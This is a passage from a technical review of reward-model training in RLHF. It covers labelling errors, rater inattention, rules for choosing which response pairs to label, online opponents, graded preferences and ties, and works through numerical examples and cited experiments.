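They prove that its expected value equals the ordinary loss on error-free labels, so with enough data the fitted gap is 6 again. By their theory, this takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, or 1.23 times for a 5% error rate. That matches the exact factor at a tie but is far below the factor of 25 at a gap of 6. The difference arises because, for large gaps, the number of labels in their guarantee already grows like $e^{2d}$ without any mistakes. This is far more than are actually needed, so mistakes add little to it.

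Both groups that compared smoothing with this correction found the correction better. Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a task where a language model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier scored the results. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model averaged 0.78, those with smoothing 0.87 and those with the correction 0.94, against 0.99 with unflipped labels. When they trained the policy directly with DPO, smoothing scored lower than ordinary DPO (0.83 against 0.88).

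Luo and colleagues found the same with a small language model and 19,852 comparisons, after flipping the labels on 10%, 20% or 30% of them. They measured how often a reward model scored each policy's answers higher than those of a policy trained on the original labels. The averages were 40.7% for plain DPO, 36.8% with smoothing and 45.3% with the correction.

These language-model tests measured the quality of the policy's answers, not the size of the learned gaps. A simulation by Luo and colleagues, in which they knew the true weights, comes closer to measuring the gaps. With 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random, the weights from a standard fit had an average relative error of 0.632, compared with 0.385 for a fit that included an error rate. The angle between the fitted and true weights barely changed, from 0.383 to 0.374, so nearly all the improvement was in the scale of the weights. The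 corrected fit's error was still more than twice the 0.162 of a fit trained on unflipped labels.

### Do mistakes persist when the difference is obvious?

The ceiling exists only if raters still mislabel some pairs when the gap is very large. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) treats it as more realistic to concentrate flipped labels on close comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a flip vary from pair to pair and estimates it from features such as response length and the reward margin.

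There is some evidence that raters make labelling mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and averaged the score gaps the models gave each pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average favoured the response that the rater had rejected. In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The rater chose a reply that said studying can be very challenging over one that listed several strategies, and the reward models scored the chosen reply 5.86 lower on average.

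They then sorted held-back pairs by this average and had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, label them again. GPT-4's labels matched 95.6% of the original labels in the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly favoured the rater's choice, and only 16.4% in the 500 where they favoured it least. Many labels therefore seem to be wrong on pairs that are not close. The figures don't give an error rate for lopsided pairs, though, because the sorting gathers the suspicious labels at one end and GPT-4 also makes mistakes.

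Mistakes on lopsided pairs are at least easier to find. With a 5% error rate, more than 95% of the votes for the dangerous answer over the correct one are mistakes, but only 8% of the votes for the clumsy answer are mistakes. Luo and colleagues' method looks for labels that strongly conflict with the fitted model's predictions and reduces or reverses their weight. In simulations with mistakes only on clear pairs, it found 95% of the mistakes, and 91% of the labels it flagged were wrong. In the language-model test, where the flipped labels were spread over all pairs, it found about 30% of them and also flagged 11% to 13% of the correct labels.

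Finding the mistakes still doesn't reveal the size of the gap. If a developer reverses every vote for the dangerous answer, the labels become unanimous and the best-fitting gap is infinite again. Luo and colleagues make a related point about the whole reward scale. Clear-cut labels fix the direction of the weights but not their scale, which has to come from closer comparisons, where mistakes can't be distinguished from ordinary disagreement.

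### Differences that raters overlook

A rater who makes no random mistakes may still miss a difference. In the model by Xing introduced earlier, the log-odds of a choice are $\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference a careful rater would see and $\beta$ is the rater's attention. This comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people stop gathering information once the effort outweighs the benefit. In that theory, $\beta$ is one divided by the effort of getting information, so differences that are hard to check get a small $\beta$.

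If $\beta$ were the same for every pair, it would do little harm, because the ratios between gaps would stay the same and a change to $\tau$ could compensate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates noisier raters in an equivalent way and notes that halving every gap turns 90% agreement into 75%. By contrast, a constant error rate compresses large gaps far more than small ones. Uneven attention compresses whichever gaps are hard to see, even if they are large.

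Raising $\Delta$ by one unit moves the log-odds by only $\beta$. Each label's effect on the estimate of $\Delta$ shrinks by the same factor, which is why the information formula given earlier contains $\beta^2$. Xing also proves a lower bound on the number of labels needed to find out which response is better. For a difference of 6 and at most a 5% chance of error, one label from a fully attentive rater is enough, but the bound is about 9 labels when $\beta=0.1$ and 900 when $\beta=0.01$.

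When nobody knows $\beta$, the information about $\Delta$ and $\beta$ together forms a matrix, in which $q=\sigma(\beta\Delta)$:

$$q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix}\beta^2 & \beta\Delta\\ \beta\Delta & \Delta^2\end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is zero, so the labels measure only the product of the two unknowns. No number of labels can therefore distinguish the hidden drug interaction from a small difference that raters noticed.

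Uneven attention from raters can make the fitted ranking wrong even when the majority is right on every pair. In an example by Xing, careful raters would put A first, B second and C third. Hurried raters prefer A to B and A to C by only 60 to 40, because those differences are subtle, but prefer B to C by 88 to 12. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C raises its score so much.

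All of these mathematical results assume the attention model. Xing tested one of its implications on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena. Under any single set of rewards, the log-odds around a loop of three or more language models must add up to zero, but they need not if attention varies. Nonzero sums accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with about 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone ($p=0.008$). This is evidence against a single reward scale for those votes. It is weaker evidence about attention, because pooling different prompts and voters can create the same pattern, and the effect shrank when ties counted as half a win for each side ($p=0.06$).

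A perceptual experiment gives a more direct look at $\beta$ because the true differences were known. In it, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Xing found that the slope linking the true difference to the log-odds of a correct choice ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 between participants. The same difference therefore looked six times as large in one person's choices as in another's, although eyesight and effort may explain this as well as attention. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed difference (its direction and size together) and 0.0001 bits about its size alone. The second figure is so low almost entirely because, by design, either bar was equally likely to be the closer one at every size of difference.

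## Choosing which pairs to label

Human labels cost more than generated responses, so a developer usually has far more candidate pairs than raters can label. Active selection uses the current reward model to decide which pairs to send to raters. The developer trains a reward model on the labels collected so far, uses it to score every candidate pair, has raters label the highest-scoring ones, then retrains and repeats. Several rules exist for scoring a pair, and they often rank pairs differently.

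### Four rules, four different choices

Entropy sampling favours the pair whose label is hardest to predict. If the current model expects a share $\hat p$ of raters to prefer the first response, the pair's score is

$$-\hat p\log_2 \hat p-(1-\hat p)\log_2(1-\hat p)$$

The entropy of the predicted label is 1 bit at a predicted tie and close to zero for a lopsided pair. The maximum-difference rule favours the pair with the largest predicted gap, which has the lowest entropy. *Reviving The Classics* notes that rules of this kind are better suited to finding very good items than to learning an accurate model.

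D-optimal design also considers how much the developer already knows about the features that separate the two responses. The determinant of the information matrix grows as the region in which the weights probably lie gets smaller, so the developer labels the pairs that raise it most. One extra label multiplies the determinant by

$$1+\hat p(1-\hat p)\,s^2$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the current estimate of that pair's gap. A pair scores well if its label is hard to predict and its gap is poorly known.

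Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a rule based on "remaining uncertainty", which is half the width of the estimated gap's confidence interval minus the size of the estimated gap. It is positive if the interval includes zero, so that the developer can't yet tell which response is better.

Suppose raters have compared the correct painkiller answer with the clumsy one 100 times, and the clumsy answer with the dangerous one 100 times. They have also compared the correct answer 36 times with a stern one that is equally clear and accurate but colder in tone. The fitted weights are 0.5 for clarity, 5.5 for accuracy and 0.6 for tone. The developer can now buy one more label, either on one of these three pairs or on a new pair that compares the clumsy answer with one that is half a unit less accurate because its limit is moderately too high. The confidence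 intervals extend two standard errors either way.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Standard error | Entropy (bits) | Growth of determinant | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct against clumsy | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 1.0% | −0.09 |
| Correct against stern | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 2.8% | 0.10 |
| Clumsy against moderately wrong | 2.75 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 3.5% | −1.18 |
| Correct against dangerous | 6 | 1.58 | 0.03 | 0.6% | −2.83 |

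Each rule picks a different pair. Entropy sampling pairs the correct answer with the clumsy one, although 100 raters have already compared those two. Maximum difference pairs the correct answer with the dangerous one, and D-optimal design pairs it with the moderately wrong one. The remaining-uncertainty rule picks the correct and stern answers, the only pair whose order is still in doubt.

A developer who cares about one particular gap can use G-optimal design, a relative of the D-optimal rule, to reduce the variance of predictions on pairs chosen in advance. If the target is the gap between the correct and dangerous answers, one more label on the moderately wrong pair reduces the variance of the estimated gap by 3.3%. A label on the target pair itself reduces it by 0.6%, and a label on correct against clumsy by 0.02%. Labeling the pair with the milder error is again the better way to measure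 the large gap, provided that accuracy has the same weight in both pairs.

Entropy sampling also fails to distinguish between two kinds of 50% prediction. The developer may know that two responses are equally good, or may think that gaps of 6 and −6 are equally likely and not know which response is better. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases. A label on the known tie provides no information, but a label on the other pair provides 0.975 bits about which response is better, because nearly every rater would pick the better response.

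BatchBALD, another of the rules in *Reviving The Classics*, scores pairs by this expected gain in knowledge, but it requires a model that estimates its own uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used the same idea to teach robots from human choices. People found the resulting questions easier to answer, and the robots learned faster. The pairs to look for are those that are hard for the model to predict but easy for a person to judge.

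### Tests with reward models as raters

*Reviving The Classics* compares eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets, using responses from three open language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B). Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of human raters. In each round the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, giving 22,500 possible pairs of responses to the same prompt. Each rule chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a random 20,000 of these. The researchers then retrained a small neural network on all the labels collected so far. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

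There are too many possible batches to check every one, so the researchers start from the information matrix of the whole pool. For each pair, they calculate how much the matrix's determinant would fall if that pair had slightly less weight, then label the pairs with the largest effect. For a single pair, that effect is proportional to $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ times the variance of its gap, as in the formula above.

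Reward models learned more from the same number of labels when pairs were chosen by either of two D-optimal rules, one of which also counts the information from earlier rounds, than by any of the other six rules. Results were also more consistent between runs with the D-optimal rules, while they varied a lot with the others. Entropy sampling was among those six, so closeness alone is a poor criterion. A two-dimensional example in the paper helps to explain why. Entropy sampling compared points with nearly equal rewards, along the contour lines of the reward function. Maximum difference kept comparing extreme points with many others. D-optimal design chose varied pairs and often compared many points with the same one as an anchor.

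Smaller batches made the D-optimal rules more efficient because the researchers could update the model more often between choices of pairs. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes because the network's inputs were precomputed embeddings.

The researchers then allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. All the rules became more efficient, and entropy sampling improved the most, though the D-optimal rules stayed ahead. This is probably because responses to the same prompt share many features, so when their rewards are close, their features often are too. Responses to different prompts can have similar rewards and still differ in many ways. The gain could be smaller with human raters, who may lack a common standard for such comparisons.

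The study measured how well each trained reward model ranked 500 responses to a new prompt, and how good its top choice was. Both measures depend only on the order in which the model ranks the responses, so they don't show whether D-optimal design achieved its aim of precisely estimating all the weights, including their overall scale.

### Choosing pairs to get every order right

Zhao and Jun explicitly aim for a reward model that correctly predicts the better response in every pair of a fixed collection, using as few labels as possible. They object that D-optimal and G-optimal designs are based only on the width of a confidence interval, not its position. Even a wide interval for the difference in reward settles the order if it lies entirely above zero, but a narrow one that includes zero doesn't.

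They illustrate the extra labelling with $d$ unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except the last, which has a small gap $\varepsilon$. Finding the order of a pair takes a number of labels roughly proportional to $1/[\text{gap}^2\,p(1-p)]$, so the last pair needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as many as each of the others. The G-optimal method they examine tries to estimate every gap equally precisely, so it labels all $d$ pairs almost equally often until the order of the last one is clear. This takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Under their rule, the developer stops labelling each easy pair once its order is clear, which reduces the total to the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the totals are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

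The rule saves labels by not measuring large gaps precisely. In the painkiller example, the 95% interval for the gap between the correct and dangerous answers runs from about 2.8 to 9.2. The order is settled, so the rule assigns no further labels to that pair while any other order is in doubt. But with $\tau=1$, the policy should favour the correct answer by an extra factor of 17 if the gap is at the low end of the interval, and by nearly 10,000 if it is at the high end.

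The choice also depends heavily on how cautious the developer is. The confidence intervals in the theory are much wider than two standard errors. For the pairs above, with a 5% chance of error, they would extend about 5.5 standard errors either way. The dangerous answer would then have the greatest remaining uncertainty, 2.7, and the rule would select it first. As the intervals widen, the rule shifts from near-ties toward pairs whose gaps are poorly known.

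Zhao and Jun prove guarantees for a more elaborate algorithm that plans its labels in rounds. It spends labels where a gap's standard error is largest relative to the gap's size. They show that the leading term in the number of labels matches the minimum any method could achieve, up to a factor of $1/[8p(1-p)]$ evaluated at the largest gap. That factor is below 1 when the largest gap is 1, but about 51 when it is 6.

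Other terms in the guarantee also grow exponentially with the largest gap. The length of the algorithm's initial warm-up phase is proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]$ for the most lopsided pair. With 100 pairs, 15 features, a largest gap of 6 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives roughly 500 million warm-up labels. Zhao and Jun used 75 in their own simulation with the same numbers of pairs and features. The formula gives such a large number because the proof determines the order of a pair by estimating the size of its gap. The expression $1/[\text{gap}^2\,p(1-p)]$ is about 5 for a gap of 1, 11 for a gap of 6 and 220 for a gap of 10, although one rater would almost certainly order the last pair correctly.

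They tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. A fixed language model, Gemma 2 2B, supplied the features, and each round added 50 labels from the dataset. Averaged over 50 runs, their rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early and then stopped improving. Entropy sampling, which they call uncertainty sampling, started slowly and eventually came close to their rule's accuracy. This fits the formula for remaining uncertainty, which favors a wide interval, as D-optimal design does, and a small estimated gap, as entropy sampling does.

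They also used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. On average, their rule did better than all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets. The advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

The simulation ran the round-based algorithm on 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones whose features all differed in nearly the same way. Entropy sampling used its labels on the hard pairs, which gave little information about the other features. It settled the order of far fewer pairs than any other method.

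### When closeness works and when it fails

Two papers from autumn 2026 reach opposite conclusions about entropy sampling. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) studied comparative judgement, in which teachers grade essays by comparing two at a time. It simulated 5 to 25 items with 5 to 30 comparisons per item and ran each setting 50 times. When judges were fairly consistent, entropy sampling recovered the true ranking best. At the highest noise level, it was better to choose the comparison expected to most increase the spread of the estimates relative to their uncertainty.

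Choosing pairs with close rewards works better here because the essays share no features. Each essay has its own unknown quality, so every comparison involves exactly two unknowns, and the difference in features has the same length for every pair. Choosing pairs with close rewards therefore doesn't conflict with choosing pairs with different features. That conflict remains for a reward model that scores thousands of unrelated texts from shared features.

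In the simulations, replacing 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses barely affected the ranking when noise was moderate. In a reward model's training data, the same replacement would reverse 15% of the clear-cut labels and limit any reward gap fitted directly to those choice frequencies to 1.7.

Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a warning by the assessment researcher Tom Bramley that adaptive selection artificially inflates the reliability scores used in comparative judgement. Suppose all the essays are equally good and every judgement is a coin toss. An essay that happens to win its first few comparisons gets a high estimate, so an adaptive scheme pairs it with other highly rated essays. It wins about half of these comparisons, as a truly strong essay would, and keeps its high estimate. With random pairing, it would have won about half its comparisons against average essays, and its estimate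 would have dropped back. The false spread in the estimates raises the standard reliability score, which increases with their spread relative to their error. Training a reward model on adaptively chosen near-ties could stretch the reward scale in the same way.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that entropy sampling can be worse than choosing pairs at random. They studied the case where developers combine a few human labels with many from an AI judge, a language model that compares responses. The experiments used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, 17 AI judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. "Policy regret" in the table measures how far the policy implied by the trained reward model is from the one implied by a reference model fitted to separate human choices.

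| Selection rule | Policy regret (× 10⁻³) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before any new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Entropy sampling | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Entropy sampling left the implied policy further from the reference than it was before any new labels. Regret depends on the sizes of the gaps as well as their order, so it is more relevant here than a test of ranking. The rules differed by just over one percentage point in accuracy but almost sevenfold in regret, so many of the errors are probably in the sizes of the gaps. Near-ties give almost no information about the reward scale, which would help explain why entropy sampling did poorly. The judges' biases may also matter more on close pairs, where a slight bias can change the majority choice. However, the reference is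 itself a fitted reward model, not a direct measurement of what people want.

The rule in the last row of the table, which Du and colleagues designed, discounts information that could just as well be about the judge's bias. Suppose a judge favours longer responses by an unknown amount. If the better response is also longer in every chosen pair, the judge's labels cannot separate quality from length. If it is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, the bias cancels and the developer loses nothing. With an 80–20 split, about 64% of the information about quality remains, assuming equal differences in quality and length and equally uncertain labels. The full formula subtracts the lost part from the information matrix:

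$$\mathcal I_{\text{effective}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top$$

Here $A$ is the apparent information about the human reward, $D$ the information about the bias, and $C$ their overlap. Checking an AI judge against people on a random sample doesn't remove the problem, because errors that cancel across random pairs may not cancel across the selected ones. The adjusted rule reduced average regret by 19% compared with ordinary D-optimal design, and did better in 12 of 15 random splits of the data.

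### Pairs generated during training

So far the developer has chosen from a fixed pool. In online RLHF, the policy keeps producing new responses as it improves, and the developer must decide what to compare them with. Many methods take one response from the current policy and one from an older model, often the reference model from before RLHF.

Comparing responses with weak opponents, which Chen and colleagues warn about, can greatly increase the number of labels needed. Suppose the policy can produce an excellent response or one that is one unit worse, and the developer learns about both only by comparing them with an older model's response. If the older response is 6 units below the excellent one, the two win 99.75% and 99.33% of their comparisons, so the developer has to detect a difference of 0.42 percentage points. The table gives the approximate number of labels needed for the difference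 in win rates to equal two standard errors.

| Distance from the opponent up to the excellent response | Labels needed to tell the two responses apart |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67 |
| 2 | 108 |
| 4 | 580 |
| 6 | 4,100 |
| 8 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 222,000 |

Once the distance is large, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra unit. Comparing the two responses directly takes about 15 labels by the same standard, wherever they lie on the scale.

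No excellent opponent is available at the start, so Chen and colleagues replace the opponent in stages. In each stage, the developer fixes an opponent model, trains the policy to beat it as often as possible, and makes the resulting policy the next opponent. If an ideal response beats the current opponent almost every time, a policy trained to nearly the same win rate must also win well over half its comparisons, which makes it better than the opponent by at least a constant amount. The opponent therefore gets close to the best after about as many stages as there are units in the reward range.

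Near the top, win rate becomes a good guide to reward. If a response's reward is at most 1 higher than the opponent's, its shortfall in reward is provably no more than $20R$ times its shortfall in win rate, where $R$ is the range of rewards. Without this condition, the factor could be as large as $e^R$. The algorithm also adds a bonus that encourages the policy to try responses that might beat the opponent. This bonus is based on possible win rate, whereas earlier methods based it on possible reward.

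In their polynomial guarantee, the number of labels is proportional to $R^7$. This is a theoretical advance over exponential growth, but ignoring constants, $R^7$ is larger than $e^R$ until the range $R$ reaches about 21. When $R$ is 6, $R^7$ is about 280,000 and $e^R$ is about 403. The main theorem also assumes that the win probability is a weighted sum of features, although the paper has an extension to more general models. The proof therefore establishes how the number of labels grows as the range becomes very large, but gives little evidence about which method needs fewer labels in practice.

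Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model supplying the labels. On new prompts like those in training, their method, SE-POPO, won 73.3% of comparisons. Iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus, won 72.4%, and XPO, which has a reward-based bonus, won 73.0%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark judged by another language model with a correction for length, SE-POPO scored 40.1%, iterative DPO 36.1% and XPO 38.2%. The gains are modest, and because SE-POPO changes both the opponent and the bonus, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of either.

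A separate test used iterative DPO throughout and varied only the opponent. The researchers drew either both responses from the current policy, or one from the current policy and one from the initial model. After two rounds, the two versions had nearly equal win rates against the initial model, 86.95% and 86.83%, but the average reward was −3.35 with two current responses and −4.09 with one from the initial model. After three rounds, the win rates were 91.2% and 89.4%, while the average rewards differed by 2.6. (The paper appears to swap the last two averages, judging by its main results.) A developer who looked only at win rates against the initial model would have missed most of the improvement.

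Later work hasn't removed the exponential factor altogether. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy a larger bonus for responses whose features past comparisons have covered poorly, and periodically refreshes the opponent. The confidence width in its theory still grows exponentially with the bound on the reward weights, so in practice the method replaces that width with a value estimated from past comparisons.

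*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) compares each new policy with the one immediately before it. That should keep many of the gaps small, but the proof has to cover the largest gap the model allows, even if the algorithm rarely makes such a comparison. The bound on total lost reward therefore contains the square root of $1/[p(1-p)]$ at that gap. To keep the average loss below a fixed level, the guarantee requires a number of rounds proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]$, which is 405 at a gap of 6.

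### The costs of close comparisons

Near-ties have drawbacks that selection formulas usually leave out. Raters disagree about them, so a developer may need many labels to find the better response. Raters also tend to take longer over them. A label at a tie carries about 2.4 times as much information about the gap as a label at a gap of 2, so that advantage disappears if the close pair takes 2.4 times as long to label.

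A vote can also be close because hurried raters overlooked a large difference, such as the deadly drug interaction. Entropy sampling would send that pair to more hurried raters, who would keep missing it. The developer needs a pharmacist's judgement here, but can't tell that from predicted votes.

The rules also depend on the current reward model, which may be wrong about the pairs that matter. Suppose it has learned to favour confident answers and predicts a gap of 6 between two answers whose true gap is 0.5. The developer would underestimate the information in a label on that pair by a factor of 95 and probably never ask for one. Overtraining makes this worse, because when the average margin is near 11, as in the reward models Pukdee and colleagues trained, a label on a typical pair would appear to carry almost no information.

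D-optimal design similarly overlooks pairs of answers with nearly identical embeddings, such as two that differ by a single digit. *Reviving The Classics* lists the method's dependence on informative embeddings as a limitation.

Adding some randomly chosen pairs gives the developer a chance to discover such errors. Jayasinghe and colleagues also add a phase of random exploration, which they need for their mathematical guarantee. They prove that the estimates approach the truth if the developer keeps comparing every pair often enough. Without that phase, entropy sampling and their own rules can neglect some pairs forever.

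Lopsided pairs can be useful for training a policy directly because their order is so reliable. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng and colleagues (2025) paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter model with responses from an even weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model, treating the larger model's response as the better one. Preference training on these pairs improved an 8-billion-parameter model enough to match Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had used much stronger models for supervision. The policy could learn which direction to move in from these pairs, even though neither response was especially good.

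Wang and colleagues' reward model learned superficial patterns when trained on only the strongest preferences, so that result doesn't mean the widest gaps are the best training data. Clear wins push a reward model in a useful direction only if the responses differ in the qualities that matter.

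## Asking raters how much better, and timing their answers

A choice between two responses has only two possible outcomes, however well a developer chooses the pairs. The developer could get more information from the same rater by asking how much better the chosen response is, or by recording how long the rater took to decide. Either might distinguish a gap of 6 from a gap of 9 when the choices look the same.

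### Three ways to put a grade into the loss

Suppose raters mark the chosen response as "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better". A developer can turn that grade into a required margin $m$, a weight $w$ or a target probability $z$. With $d$ as the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, the three losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(d-m)$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{weight}} = -w\log\sigma(d)$$

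$$\mathcal L_{\text{target}} = -z\log\sigma(d)-(1-z)\log\sigma(-d)$$

A margin of $m$ keeps the loss high until the gap between the two rewards exceeds $m$. Giving a label a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times. A target of 0.75 trains the model to predict that 75% of raters would make the same choice.

The losses behave very differently when every rater prefers the correct painkiller answer to the dangerous one. The table uses the same small update steps as the earlier calculation, with $\eta=0.1$.

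| Loss | Updates to reach a gap of 6 | Final gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4,084 | no limit |
| Weight of 3 | 1,361 | no limit |
| Margin of 3 | 260 | no limit |
| Target of 0.95 | never reaches it | 2.9 |

The margin and the weight make the gap grow faster but don't limit its size. The target sets the size at which the gap stops growing, which the developer chose in advance by deciding how large a gap the grade represents.

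A margin also changes the best-fitting gap when raters disagree. Suppose every rater attaches a margin of 1 to their choice between the correct and clumsy answers, and a margin of 3 to their choice between the correct and dangerous answers. The best-fitting gap rises from 0.5 to 0.9 for the first pair and from 6 to 9.0 for the second. For lopsided pairs, the margin adds to the log-odds gap, so the result depends on how the developer numbered the grades.

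Giving all of a pair's labels the same weight doesn't change the gap that fits them best. The weight matters when the model can't fit every pair exactly with the same parameters. Even then, tripling the weight on the lopsided pair raises the extra loss from predicting a gap of 4 instead of 6 to only 0.033, less than a tenth of the extra loss from an error of the same size on the close pair.

### What developers found

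*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open language models, tested two sizes of margin on a reward model for helpfulness. Raters had used four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. The margin improved accuracy on pairs where one response was more clearly better, and a larger margin improved it further. It also pushed the reward scores towards two extremes, which fits the calculation above.

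Meta then dropped the margin because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), improvements diminished after the dataset grew. This suggests that a margin improves ranking little when labels are plentiful, but it doesn't show whether the margin made the large gaps more accurate.

Llama 3's raters used four grades to say how much better the preferred response was. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta merged the top two grades and discarded the pairs with lower grades. The discarded pairs were the closer comparisons, which help to set the scale of the reward model's scores.

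*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared the losses on the same graded data and reported overall RewardBench scores. One set of reward models started from scratch, and the other started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | From scratch | After training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The weighted loss did better both times. In training from scratch, the margin left the average score unchanged, but it raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8. These tests again measure how well the model ranks responses, not how well it estimates the size of the gaps between them.

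Wang and colleagues measured the strength of each preference with their ten reward models instead of asking raters. On the pairs with the strongest preferences, adding a margin alone helped only a little, because the differences were already large. Combining the margin with label smoothing worked better.

Lambert says that most developers still reduce grades to "chosen" and "rejected", and that no way of using the extra information has become standard. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes both margins and target probabilities. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) by default gives grade 1 a margin of 1, grade 2 a margin of 2 and so on, then multiplies the margin by a coefficient that the developer sets. This spaces the grades equally, though there is no particular reason to think that raters do.

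### Reading a grade as a share of raters

Liu, Pan and colleagues give a statistical basis for the target-probability loss. They assume that the labels for a pair, which are numbers between 0 and 1, average out to the true share of people who prefer the first response. Ordinary choices, labeled 0 or 1, satisfy this under the Bradley-Terry model. A five-level scale would use 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response.

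If the assumption holds, the loss has the same best fit whatever scale raters use, and a finer scale only reduces the noise. Suppose raters use only the two levels nearest the true share. For the correct and clumsy answers, where that share is 62%, some raters say "same" and others "slightly better", and a label has a fifteenth of the variance of a plain choice. For the correct and dangerous answers, where it is 99.75%, the variance falls only to a quarter. Measuring that gap to within half a unit then takes 402 labels instead of 1,622.

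The estimate still depends on rare events. One rater in 101 would have to say "slightly better" about the dangerous pair, whereas one in 404 would have chosen the dangerous answer. Nothing ensures that real raters will say "slightly better" at that rate. If 5% of them do so out of caution, regardless of how much better the answer is, the fitted gap drops from 6 to 4.2.

Liu, Pan and colleagues tested the idea on two small language models. They took win probabilities from a 27-billion-parameter reward model and drew labels from those probabilities at several levels of detail. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

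| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact win probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Plain choice | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle option. On held-back pairs from the training dataset, the scales differed by about half a percentage point or less. The labels were simulated to satisfy the assumption, so the experiment measured how much fine grades help when raters use them perfectly. It did not test whether people can use them that way.

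### What a tie adds

Many datasets don't let raters record ties, and many developers discard the ties that are recorded. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a project on judging generated music, excludes tied preferences from training.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model. With a parameter $\theta\geq 1$, the chance of preferring response 1 outright is

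$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+\theta e^{r_2}}$$

Swapping the rewards gives the probability of preferring response 2, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With $\theta=2$, raters call a tie in a third of the pairs where both responses are equally good.

If raters must pick a winner and flip a coin when they see a tie, an ordinary reward model learns gaps that are too small. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that the shortfall never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, or 0.22 when $\theta=2$. At that value, a gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.45 and a gap of 6 to 5.8. They stress that most gaps in real data are small, and the shortfall is proportionally larger for small gaps. For a lopsided pair, the shortfall is minor and far smaller than the effect of a 5% labelling error rate.

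Allowing ties also adds information about large gaps. At a gap of 6 with $\theta=2$, about one rater in 271 would call the correct answer and the dangerous answer equal, and one in 808 would prefer the dangerous one. If $\theta$ is known, measuring the gap to within half a unit takes about 815 labels with a tie option and 1,303 with forced choices.

The clearest effect of ties was to reduce overconfidence. In another experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues trained models on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. Without ties, Gemma's average loss on held-out pairs, measured against the large reward model's probabilities, was 6.48, whereas predicting 50% for every pair would have given 0.69. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, Gemma's loss fell to 0.60, and Llama's fell from 1.04 to 0.33. Training on a tie pulls the gap between its two scores towards zero, and because the model uses the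 same parameters for every pair, this also limits the gaps on other pairs.

Ranking accuracy barely changed as the share of ties in the training data rose from 0% to 75%. Llama's RewardBench score stayed between 75.5% and 77.5% and Gemma's between 82.4% and 84.9%, with no steady trend. Training only on ties ruined both models, because a constant reward fits such data perfectly.

### Scores instead of gaps

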